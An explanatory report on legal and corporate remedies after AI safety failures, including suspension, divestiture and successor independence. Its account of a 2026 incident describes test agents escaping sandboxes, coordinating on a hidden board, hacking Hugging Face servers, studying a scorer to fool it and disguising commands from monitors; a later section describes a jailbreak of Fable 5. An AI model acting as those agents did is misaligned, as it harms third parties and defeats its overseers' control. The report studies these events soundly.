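# Transferring control of an AI developer after a safety failure, and whether the successor must be independent

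## What changes hands when control of an AI developer is transferred?

A transfer of control of an AI developer is a change in who can decide what the company trains, releases and spends. It can happen through a sale of shares, the election of new directors, the appointment of new managers or a court order. Most such changes are ordinary business. The difficult ones follow a safety failure, an event in which the developer's system escaped the limits on it, or in which the system or the developer's handling of it caused or nearly caused serious harm. Regulators, courts, owners and the public may then ask whether the same people should keep running the company. If not, they must also decide whether the successor (the person, company or public body that takes over) must be free of ties to the people being replaced.

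In July 2026, for example, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The test, ExploitGym, measures how well a model can hack. Each agent (a model that acts through software tools) gets a program with a known weakness and must exploit it to retrieve a hidden piece of data, the "flag". OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol, which it sells, and a research model it never meant to release, which carried out most of the intrusion. The agents ran in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI left out some of the safeguards that customers' versions have.

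The sandboxes had no direct internet access, but agents could install software packages from Artifactory, a shared service that could reach the internet. OpenAI's technical report of 26 August describes how agents found unknown flaws in Artifactory and used it as a relay from 8 July. They collected login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed online, and used these along with flaws in Hugging Face's own software to run commands on 41 of its production servers between 11 and 13 July. They gained full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories.

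Hugging Face, the victim, disclosed the intrusion first. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, attributed the intrusion to an autonomous AI agent system, but the company did not yet know whose, and it reported the matter to law enforcement. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer, asking whether the breach had affected its own data. OpenAI's own alarm went off on 19 July. On 20 July its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these credentials after the break-in. OpenAI (2026) told the public on 21 July. Perrigo (2026), in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI*, pointed out that for several days nobody at OpenAI had been aware of what its models were doing.

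More than a month passed before a full account appeared. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dodged journalists' questions on 23 July, saying the investigation was still running. On 26 August OpenAI published its technical report, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's premises. They found that roughly 1,200 agents, which should have been working in isolation, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board inside Artifactory, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

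OpenAI described the agents as looking for the answers to their tasks, while METR concluded that they seemed mainly to be studying the automated scorer so that they could fool it. METR also found that agents had disguised some of their commands in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, always on a small scale, whereas OpenAI wrote that no attempt it had observed altered the logs that its graders and monitors see. These last two claims may be compatible, but an investigator who relies on such logs to establish who knew what would want to know whether they are.

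METR's work is good evidence about the agents but almost none about the conduct of staff and managers, for which OpenAI itself remains the most detailed public source. The agreed scope excluded OpenAI's own investigation and its planned repairs. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, though METR stated that nothing important to the conclusions had been removed without a note in the text. METR took no payment apart from free use of OpenAI's models, but it acknowledged that its wish to keep developers willing to invite outsiders had influenced some judgement calls in the drafting.

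### Who counts as responsible

In a transfer, "those responsible" are the owners, directors, managers or staff who are found, through a stated process, to have materially contributed to the failure by what they did or failed to do. OpenAI's chronology includes people at several levels who might meet this definition.

In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an earlier version of the message board and other agents accessing the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged agents scanning the internal network. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym, and the on-call staff advised that the run could continue. A week later, the agents' traffic took Artifactory down, and responders found that intruders had administrator-level control of it. Security staff rebuilt the service. The cyber tests resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet within about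 a day.

The fault seems to lie more with OpenAI's organisation than with the on-call staff. OpenAI wrote that in early July, the leaders in charge of detecting and responding to incidents did not know of the message board or grasp its significance. What one team had seen in May had not reached the people making decisions in July. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI conceded weaknesses in how it escalated early warnings, and promised clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

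Other decisions were made earlier, by researchers who may not be the people who answered the alarm in June. OpenAI already had monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it had not switched them on for these tests. It estimates that the version in use by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. In training, agents had received rewards after probing infrastructure they were not supposed to touch. ExploitGym's 898 tasks also included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, some of which may be impossible, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from that group.

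Posts also change hands. On 12 July, before OpenAI had discovered the attack, PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026) reported that the head of safety systems was leaving and that the safety teams would now answer to a research executive. The report does not connect the departure with the incident. But the change means an inquiry has to ask who held a post in May and June, since dismissing the present holder might remove someone who arrived afterwards.

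Directors are relevant because the OpenAI Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the company's safety practices. The committee also oversaw the review of the incident. Such a review can reveal a great deal about staff and managers, but it is a poor way to judge whether the committee itself asked the right questions before July.

There are very few findings about the owners' role. OpenAI limited its report to technical lessons, and METR limited its own to the agents' behaviour. On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, the operating company. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* quoted him blaming an "internal culture" that puts growth ahead of safety. If a court agreed, responsibility would extend to the executives and directors who set those priorities, and conceivably to investors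 who pressed for them.

According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, the complaint also alleges that OpenAI had publicly reported 27 losses of control while telling investigators of more than 80. It describes a further escape on 20 September, which OpenAI detected within minutes, though the training run continued for another two hours. If proved, a repeat after such a public warning would count more heavily against managers and directors than against the staff who were on call in June. No court has yet tested these allegations. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified.

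Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* reports an argument by Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI that no American agency has both the mandate and the expertise to investigate the technical facts and OpenAI's conduct. As far as they knew, everyone who had examined the incident had done so with OpenAI's consent. They want a federal body modeled on the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air accidents and can compel evidence. State attorneys general can subpoena documents, but someone still has to understand them. Alabama's office subpoenaed OpenAI in August, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), and California's had done so by early October, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*.

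METR has also called for independent root-cause investigations. The questions The Decoder listed from its proposal are about models, safeguards and training: what the agents did, whether a particular training run reinforced it, and whether the developer's remedies would work. With good answers, a regulator would know what broke but would need further work to decide which people should lose their posts or shares.

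### What a successor can receive

Control of a developer is spread over at least seven things, and they do not all have the same holder.

Three kinds of control belong to the company's own structure. Shares carry a claim on profits and usually votes, although some classes of share carry more votes than others, and a contract can give a small investor a veto. Board votes decide strategy and who becomes chief executive. Management posts carry the everyday authority to start a training run, approve a release or restart a test. Managers or people below them made the known errors before the attack on Hugging Face.

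Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run it. Unlike a factory or most other property, weights stay with the seller after a handover unless someone deletes or locks every other copy. Perrigo noted that once a developer has released weights for download, tracing or destroying all the copies is almost impossible.

Running a large model also takes a lot of hardware, which developers often rent. Computing contracts are therefore a separate item in the transfer, and a supplier may have the right to refuse a new customer or end the contract when the owner changes. Staff are another item, but they cannot be sold. They can resign, follow their old managers elsewhere or join a competitor, and they take their knowledge of the safety tests with them.

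Deployment rights are the legal and practical permission to offer a model to users or to run it inside the company. Internal use matters because OpenAI never offered the research model behind the attack to the public, so a ban on public release would not have affected it.

OpenAI's response shows that control over a model's weights can change while shares, board seats, management posts and customers' products stay the same. By 23 July it had shut down the known workloads that used the research model's family and locked the weights. It moved the saved versions to restricted storage and removed the available copies from the places where researchers had kept them. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the model, so researchers could no longer run it. On 29 July it found and shut down one more saved version from the same family. A successor should therefore not assume that a handover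 of weights is complete on the day of signature, since even the original developer took about a week to find every running copy.

Conversely, if a court had forced the sale of every OpenAI share on 22 July, the new owners would have started with the same staff and the same compromised research systems.

### From suspension to closure

The table lists the possible responses to a safety failure in rough order of severity, from a temporary stop to the end of the company.

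| Response | What it does | Who runs the developer | Who owns it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspension | Withdraws some or all deployment rights, for a fixed time or until the developer meets conditions | The same managers | The same owners |
| Monitor | Puts in an outsider who watches and reports | The same managers | The same owners |
| Replacement of managers | Removes some or all of the executives | New managers | The same owners |
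| Receiver | A court appoints someone to run the company or its property | The receiver | The same owners, with little or no say for the time being |
| Sale or spin-off | Passes the business to a buyer, or part of it to a new company | Whoever the successor appoints, possibly the old managers | The buyer or, in a spin-off, often the same shareholders at first |
| State ownership | A government acquires the shares or the assets | Whoever the government appoints | The state |
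| Closure | Ends the business | Nobody, once the winding-up is over | The owners keep what is left after debts |

The order is only approximate. A long suspension could ruin a developer that depends on a single model for its income, while a large developer might tolerate a monitor for years. Neither suspension nor monitoring transfers control in the sense used here, because the same people still make the decisions, within tighter limits. (OpenAI's later pauses in its own training were, in a sense, self-imposed suspensions.) After a closure, someone still has to keep or destroy the developer's model weights.

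The question of independence is most pressing in a divestiture, a sale that a regulator or court requires. A successor is independent if the people responsible for the failure have no ties of ownership, money, people or technology through which they could influence it or profit from it. A spin-off that goes to the existing shareholders lacks independence from the start if those shareholders are among the people responsible. An outright sale can also fall short, though less obviously, if the former owner keeps a retained interest in the form of shares, loans, royalties or later payments.

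Independence also doesn't guarantee competence. Few companies could take over a leading developer, and the obvious candidates are its rivals. Axios noted that Anthropic and Meta both said in the weeks after the attack that their own models had hacked real systems during testing. Either company might be wholly independent of OpenAI and still have the same problem.

As of November 2026, no frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable general models) is publicly known to have been forced to change hands after a safety failure, though a confidential settlement might not have been reported. California's suit is the most advanced publicly known government action over the Hugging Face attack, and the remedies that IBTimes UK listed do not include new owners or managers. The state wants an injunction, an order to abate the alleged public nuisance, and civil penalties of $2,500 per violation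 against each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the penalties would total $200,000 per defendant, which is very little for a company of OpenAI's size, though a court could count differently. The injunction probably matters more. Depending on its terms, it could change how OpenAI tests its models without replacing the people who run the company.

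## Who can stop an AI developer from deploying, and how is permission restored?

A developer in the United States doesn't need a licence to release an AI model, so regulators can't stop a release by suspending one. Officials who want to stop a release have to use a power that lawmakers wrote for another purpose, such as export control or consumer protection. The European Union has powers designed for AI models, but the European Commission has been able to use them only since August 2026, and so far it has only asked questions.

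The most complete example of a developer losing and regaining its deployment rights is the suspension of two Anthropic models in June 2026. A security concern, rather than a disclosed accident, prompted the suspension. The Commerce Department feared that attackers could bypass the safeguards on one of the models, but did not identify anyone the model had harmed.

### Eighteen days without Fable 5

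According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of organisations in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive cybersecurity programme. Fable 5's safeguards included classifiers, smaller AI systems that check each exchange and block anything that looks like hacking. Anthropic set them to block many harmless requests too, so that a user who got slightly past them would still be some way from anything dangerous.

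Researchers at Amazon found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. With it, Fable 5 identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the government about the finding, according to Reddie (2026) in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*.

The US government's order reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June. It required the company to get a licence before any foreign national could use either of the two models the order covered, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the national security concern. According to *Ceasefire, Not Peace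 Treaty* (2026), by the law firm Spencer Fane, the company had roughly 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everybody. Its older models stayed available.

American customers therefore lost access to the models, although the order did not forbid them to have it. Unlike a full suspension, the order presumably let Anthropic's American staff go on using the models, since it restricted foreign nationals and did not mention training or internal use as such. If officials had been worried about what the model might do inside Anthropic, they would have needed a different order.

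### Was using the model an export?

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, in which its Bureau of Industry and Security privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for a certain kind of export. The requirement takes effect at once, without the public consultation that a new rule would need. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* (2026) notes that Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to American firms selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China. But a letter covering every foreign national in the world was new. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model for national security reasons.

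Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June, revealing that Commerce had relied on two provisions. A regulation, 15 C.F.R. § 744.22, covers exports for military-intelligence uses by users from certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. A statute, 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a Harvard Law Review essay, finds the regulation an odd choice because the order applied to foreigners of every nationality and Commerce did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

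Applying export rules to any AI model that people use over the internet would raise a further difficulty. Giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States can count as a "deemed export" to that person's country, but only if technology or source code is "released." People who use Fable 5 type prompts and get answers, but never see the weights or the code. The Commerce Department has classified cloud computing as a service outside these rules, and in 2016 it explained that potential access to a technology is not a release, because it doesn't reveal the technology.

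The government would probably point to distillation, in which a rival sends a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the replies. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. If enough answers can reproduce a model's abilities, answering questions may amount to slowly handing the model over. The essay argues that the rules already face a similar case in ordinary software. An engineer can laboriously work out source code from object code, the version that a computer runs, yet the regulations exclude object code from deemed exports. That seems a good reply, although it covers only foreigners inside the United States. Whether people abroad were receiving an "export" is a separate and uncertain question.

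Lawfare viewed the government's position more favourably, calling the framework at least "facially plausible", in contrast to the administration's earlier attempt to brand Anthropic a supply chain risk. Both judgements could be right. An order can be plausible when it is issued and still lose in court a year later, and a company facing criminal penalties will usually comply before then. Legion Legaltech, a company separate from Anthropic, sued over the directive on 23 June. Commerce withdrew the controls a week later, which probably removed much of the reason for a judge to rule on the directive.

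### What Anthropic had to show

Commerce had published no standard that Anthropic could meet to have the licence requirement withdrawn. On 18 June, four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, wrote to the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, to ask what criteria he would use to withdraw it, on what timetable, and who in the administration would decide (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They also asked whether officials had given Anthropic the facts and a chance to fix the problem voluntarily, whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process in the statute, and whether models still on sale had the same capability.

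Access came back in stages. On 26 June Lutnick wrote that he had "determined that appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5. Reddie reports that the letter exempted named organisations and their foreign employees, along with Anthropic's own foreign staff, from the licence requirement. So the version with fewer safeguards returned before the public one. That order makes sense because the government could check a short list of users much faster than it could check whether a safeguard worked against everyone.

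Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 was back in use around the world on 1 July. Mythos 5 stayed limited to a set of American organisations while Anthropic negotiated wider access.

In the meantime, Anthropic worked with the government to train a better classifier, which according to Anthropic blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases. The new classifier also raises more false alarms during ordinary coding and debugging. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested both the old and the new safeguards. Anthropic, which had the most to gain from a favourable verdict, reports that CAISI's researchers agreed both were "extraordinarily strong".

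Anthropic also argued that there had been little danger. Several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit code. Spencer Fane notes that more than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated. If the threat was overstated, the new classifier can't have removed much danger, and the main change between 12 and 30 June was in how far the government trusted the company.

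The rest of the settlement supports the same conclusion, since it consisted of promises. Lutnick's letter of 30 June lists three: Anthropic would detect and address security risks, work with the government on standards for releasing current and future models, and report malicious activity. Anthropic's own list is more detailed. The company offered officials early access to models that push the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, with its engineers working alongside the government's testers. It would also give prompt warning of serious jailbreaks, share the new safeguards it built in response, and set aside computing power for joint research.

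Commerce kept the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances change or if Anthropic breaks its commitments. Spencer Fane's lawyers point out that the letter sets no criteria for doing so and gives Anthropic no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal. Anthropic's customers had no say either, though some had built products on the models. The outage was longer than the interruptions that service contracts usually compensate with credits, but shorter than those that allow a customer to leave.

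This was hard to reconcile with the executive order of 2 June, issued ten days before the directive, in which the administration disclaimed any mandatory licensing or preclearance of AI models. Yet Lutnick wrote on social media afterwards that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models*. Spencer Fane's lawyers think staged access is becoming normal through informal means. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to approved customers at first, after a government request, and the June order envisages up to 30 days of government access before a frontier model's release.

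There is no sign that anyone asked Anthropic to change its owners, directors or managers. However, Lutnick addressed the June 30 letter to Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, rather than to its chief executive, Dario Amodei, with whom the administration had quarrelled. Spencer Fane's lawyers take this as a hint that the parties had bypassed Amodei in their negotiations, though the choice of addressee is weak evidence for that. Just Security recorded that some observers already suspected the government of singling the company out, and such suspicions are hard to refute when the government's power has no published criteria. An official who disliked a particular executive could make that executive's departure an unwritten condition of lifting a suspension.

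The procedure would also have been a poor fit for the Hugging Face incident. Fable 5 had one known vulnerability, and testers could check in two weeks whether a classifier had closed it. At OpenAI, part of the problem was that warnings did not reach the people in charge. Showing that a company has fixed this requires watching how it handles the next few warnings, which takes longer and can't be done by querying the model.

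### The European Commission's powers

European law gives the Commission several powers over companies that provide general-purpose AI models, the broadly capable kind on which chatbots and agents run. The Commission exercises these powers mostly through its AI Office. Under Article 91 of the EU AI Act, it can demand the documents a provider must keep and any further information it needs to assess compliance. Springlex's *Article 91 Power to request documentation and information* (2024), a copy of the provision, shows that the Act's panel of independent scientists can also prompt such a request. Each request must include its purpose, a deadline and a warning about fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

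If the answers are not enough, Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself. The Office can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, broadly a large-scale risk that comes with the most capable models. It can appoint independent experts and require access to the model through its programming interface or by other means, including the source code. METR had no such power when it examined OpenAI's agents.

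Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission can stop a model by requesting that its provider restrict, withdraw or recall it. It can also request that the provider comply with its obligations or reduce a risk about which an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". Providers must comply with these requests. If a provider fails to do so, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, under Article 101. The same maximum applies to a provider that breaks its other duties under the Act, gives misleading information or refuses access for an evaluation.

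The Act also has something like a process for restoring permission. The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider before requesting a measure. If the provider of a systemic-risk model offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. This resembles the bargain between Anthropic and Commerce, except that the legislation provides for it and the Court of Justice can review the fines. The Act is less clear about how a provider gets a model back on the market once the Commission has had it withdrawn. Presumably the provider would have to show that the reason for the withdrawal no longer applied.

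The Commission's enforcement powers over these companies began on 2 August 2026, and it sent its first formal requests later that month. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, one set covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring of models after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data. The Commission did not name the developers that received the safety questions.

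The Commission then asked OpenAI and Anthropic about their incidents. Accounts of the timing differ. Bloomberg reported contact in October, while Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told journalists in Lisbon that further questions had gone out on what must have been Friday 6 November. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes her explanation that the companies had reported incidents, as the Act requires, but the Commission had no overall picture of how many there had been or which had occurred in Europe. She said it had learned of some from the press, and that the companies themselves sometimes did not know what their agents were doing.

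The Commission may open formal proceedings in December or January, according to anonymous Bloomberg sources cited in Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*. The Commission responded that it had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies, though some headlines had already called this an investigation. It has not announced an evaluation of OpenAI's or Anthropic's models under Article 92, or a withdrawal under Article 93.

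One reason for caution may be that the law is unsettled on the kind of accident OpenAI had. The AI Act exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers conclude that it does not apply to a model still in testing. However, a Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said that the rules do not apply during the test but do apply if the model gets out and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

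This reading is sensible, since it would be strange if a company escaped the safety rules because the model that did the damage was too experimental to sell. But the duties are mostly preventive. A developer needs to know before a test whether it must assess and reduce the risks, and on the official's account the Act would begin to apply only after the test had gone wrong. Bloomberg's sources suggested a more modest theory, that the escapes could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. This seems easier to defend for the models that OpenAI was already selling, since the company was their provider however it was using them at the time.

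Even if the Commission wins the argument, it can withdraw only what OpenAI sells in Europe, though losing a large market might persuade the company to change how it runs its tests. Articles 91 to 93 do not let the Commission remove a manager, order a sale or approve a buyer.

### Florida's request for a court order

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, has asked for a stronger restriction than either government has tried. On 28 September 2026 he filed a motion in the state court in Highlands County for a temporary injunction, an order that would bind OpenAI while his lawsuit continues. WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026) lists his requests, the first of which is a ban on developing any AI models without independent third-party guardrails and approval.

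The remaining items deal mostly with consumers. OpenAI would have to stop offering ChatGPT to minors in Florida, stop collecting data from children under 13 without proper consent, and stop prolonging conversations to keep users engaged. It would also have to stop ChatGPT from using first-person language and warn people of its risks each time they log in, according to WPTV's *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT* (2026).

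The items on minors apply only to Florida, but the ban on development, as listed, has no territorial limit. OpenAI is based in California, so a judge who granted the request would control work done almost entirely in other states. Courts can sometimes order a defendant to do or stop doing things elsewhere, but a judge would want to know why protecting Floridians requires control over training when an order about what OpenAI offers in Florida might be enough. Tom's Hardware's *Florida seeks court ruling to officially classify Sam Altman and ChatGPT* reports that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, whom the state is also suing, has separately reserved the argument that Florida's courts have no jurisdiction over him.

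Uthmeier relies on the Florida Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act. An ordinary plaintiff seeking a temporary injunction must show that it would suffer harm that money could not repair. He argues that the state, when it enforces a statute that expressly allows injunctions, needs to show only a substantial likelihood of winning the case. That would make the motion easier to win, but his main request concerns which models OpenAI may train. A consumer statute is a much less natural basis for deciding that than for stopping the company from describing ChatGPT as safe if it isn't, because a model that doesn't exist yet has not misled any customer.

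The request also does not specify who the independent third party would be or what it would have to find before approving deployment. No American body has the job of approving frontier models, so a judge who granted the motion would have to choose the third party or let OpenAI propose one, and an approver proposed by OpenAI would be less independent.

OpenAI responded that it had already paused training of its most capable models and would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. It also told FOX 13 (*Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development*) that it was willing to work with Florida and other states on industry-wide policies. The two sides may not disagree much about the immediate danger, but OpenAI would decide for itself when to end the pause, and Uthmeier wants somebody else to decide.

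The suit dates from 1 June, before the attack on Hugging Face, and began as a case about harm to users, especially children. OpenAI moved it to federal court in July. A federal judge sent it back to state court in September (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*), two weeks before the new motion. By late November, no ruling on the injunction had been publicly reported.

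State courts can impose expensive remedies on technology companies. New Mexico won a $375 million jury penalty against Meta and then a $567 million order to abate a public nuisance, according to Tom's Hardware. Florida is seeking its own public nuisance finding and penalties of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation. But requiring outside approval of a developer's research programme would be a different kind of remedy, and a court would have to supervise it for years.

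### Do duties follow a model that is sold?

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI sold anything in these disputes, so no one has tested whether a suspension or a promise would bind a new owner. If the new owner buys the developer's shares, the developer remains the same legal person and is normally still bound by its duties, its commitments and any court order against it. It is far less certain that these would bind a new owner that buys only the weights and other assets.

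Under its bargain with Commerce, Anthropic made commitments, and the department reserved the right to act if Anthropic failed to keep them. If Anthropic had sold Fable 5's weights to another American developer in July, the buyer would not have made those commitments, and Commerce would probably have needed to send the buyer a separate letter. A foreign buyer would be in a weaker position. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, it is doubtful that chatting with a model counts as a release of technology, but access to the weights probably does. Export law therefore gives the government a better claim to control a sale of the weights abroad than it had to control foreigners' use of the chatbot.

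An injunction of the kind Florida wants would ordinarily bind OpenAI, its officers and employees, and people who knowingly act together with them. That would include a buyer of one model that was working with the old management to get round the order, but an independent buyer might not be bound. A court would therefore have its own reason to examine how independent the successor was, and a more independent successor would be harder to hold to the order.

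Article 25 of the EU AI Act sets out when responsibility for a high-risk AI system, such as software that screens job applicants, passes from one company to another. Another company becomes the provider, with all the provider's duties, if it puts its own name on the system, modifies it substantially, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system in a way that makes it high-risk. The original provider then stops being the provider of that system, but it must cooperate with the new one and supply information and reasonable technical access, unless it had made clear that its system was not to be turned into a high-risk one.

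A rule like this would be useful after a forced sale, because the buyer would need the seller's knowledge of old tests and failures. It would also keep the two companies in contact, which is a problem if the sale was meant to separate them. But Article 25 does not settle the question for frontier models, because it applies to AI systems, and the duties at issue in the Commission's letters to OpenAI and Anthropic belong to the provider of a general-purpose model. The Act defines that provider as whoever develops a model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. A buyer that relaunched the model under a new brand would probably count as the provider. A buyer that kept the old name on a finished model could argue that it had not developed the model, though the Commission would surely object.

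American state laws have a similar weakness. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents to the state. Violations carry penalties of up to $1 million each, but the law does not authorize the state to suspend a model. It defines a frontier developer as someone who has trained a frontier model or begun to train one. A company that buys a finished model may therefore not count as a frontier developer unless it trains the model further with enough computing power to qualify or already trains frontier models of its own. Most rivals that could afford to buy a leading developer would be covered anyway, but an investment fund might not be.

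The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 covered transfers. If a developer handed over full intellectual property rights in a frontier model and kept none, the recipient became the "large developer" and took on the duties. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December on the understanding that the legislature would amend it to bring it closer to California's law. The 2025 clause is therefore more useful as a model for drafting than as a guide to a buyer's current duties in New York.

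The clause is a clear model for drafting, but a little too simple. If a seller kept even a minor right to use the model, the transfer would be incomplete, and the duties could stay with a company that no longer controlled the weights. A seller that gave up every right would apparently have made a complete transfer, even if it still received a share of the revenue. The clause determines who must do the safety paperwork, but it doesn't require the state to approve the recipient or address whether the seller can still profit from the model.

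### Proposals for a licence

Several researchers and advocates have proposed creating a licence for AI developers, though most were concerned with dangerous models, not unsuitable owners. Markus Anderljung, Joslyn Barnhart, Anton Korinek and colleagues set out an influential version in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023). They wanted safety standards, registration and reporting so that governments could see what developers were doing, and a means of enforcement. For enforcement, they discussed letting a supervisor impose penalties and requiring a licence to deploy frontier models, or even to develop them. A company would assess a model's dangers before release, let outsiders examine it, and monitor it afterwards.

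With a licence, the government has something definite to withhold and a developer knows whom to satisfy. That was not true of Anthropic in June. The usual objection to licences is that they protect established companies, since a newcomer must pay for the same assessments with less money. Anderljung and his colleagues acknowledged this danger. It matters more after a safety failure, because a licence that few can obtain also leaves fewer possible successors.

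The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, turned the idea into a model bill in 2024. The bill would have created a federal agency to issue permits for the most powerful systems and given it emergency powers to intervene, but Congress did not enact it. Permits would have depended mainly on whether the system was safe. Neither the bill nor the 2023 paper focused on whether a new owner was fit to take over. A permit system could be adapted to check this by adding a rule that a change of control ends the permit and the buyer has to apply again.

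In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, 2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued for regulating the company instead of the model. Many laws apply once training a model takes a certain amount of computing power. Ball and Ramakrishnan thought this a poor guide to danger, partly because developers can now improve a model in other ways, such as by letting it compute for longer before it answers. They proposed deciding which companies to regulate by features of the business, such as annual spending on AI research and development. The rules could then cover security, internal use and how the company manages risk in general.

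Regulating companies would suit the failure at OpenAI better than rules about single models. It would also be easier to extend to owners, because the regulator would already be examining the company and could ask who controls it. But Ball and Ramakrishnan focused on which companies to regulate and did not propose a fitness test for buyers. A spending threshold could also exempt a successor. If a developer had to spin off its research arm, the new company might spend too little in its first year to be covered, even though it held weights that had cost billions to produce.

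Anthropic has supported, at least in principle, a government power to block releases. After the June directive, it wrote that the government should be able to "block unsafe deployments" through a transparent and fair statutory process, a statement repeated in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026). In late November, Amodei went further and called for the government to be able to block internal use as well. Such a power could have covered the research model behind the attack on Hugging Face.

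A power over releases and internal use covers what a company does with its models and includes no test of a new owner's fitness. It might still give officials some influence over ownership. A developer that could neither sell its best model nor use it in its own research would be losing money every week, and its board might well accept a new chief executive or a friendly buyer in exchange for permission to resume. If Congress creates such a power, it would be safer to specify in the law whether officials may ask for a change of leadership or ownership.

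## Who can replace the owners, directors or managers of an AI developer?

A power to block a release does not include a power to choose who runs the company. In an ordinary corporation, shareholders elect the directors, and the directors hire and dismiss the chief executive. Neither group has to prove anything, so a board may dismiss a chief executive over a safety failure, over poor sales or without giving a reason. Outsiders who want to replace a company's leaders generally have to persuade a court that somebody broke the law, and courts want stronger grounds for removing a person than for ordering a company to change its practices.

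### The board that dismissed Sam Altman

OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023, and within a week most of the directors had lost their seats. OpenAI was then a nonprofit that controlled a profit-making subsidiary. The nonprofit had no shareholders, so the directors chose their own successors and no one else could vote them out. Two of the six directors, Altman and Brockman, also ran the company. The other four were OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and three outsiders, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. These four made the decision, explaining only that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with the board. They also removed Brockman as chairman, and he resigned from the company the same day.

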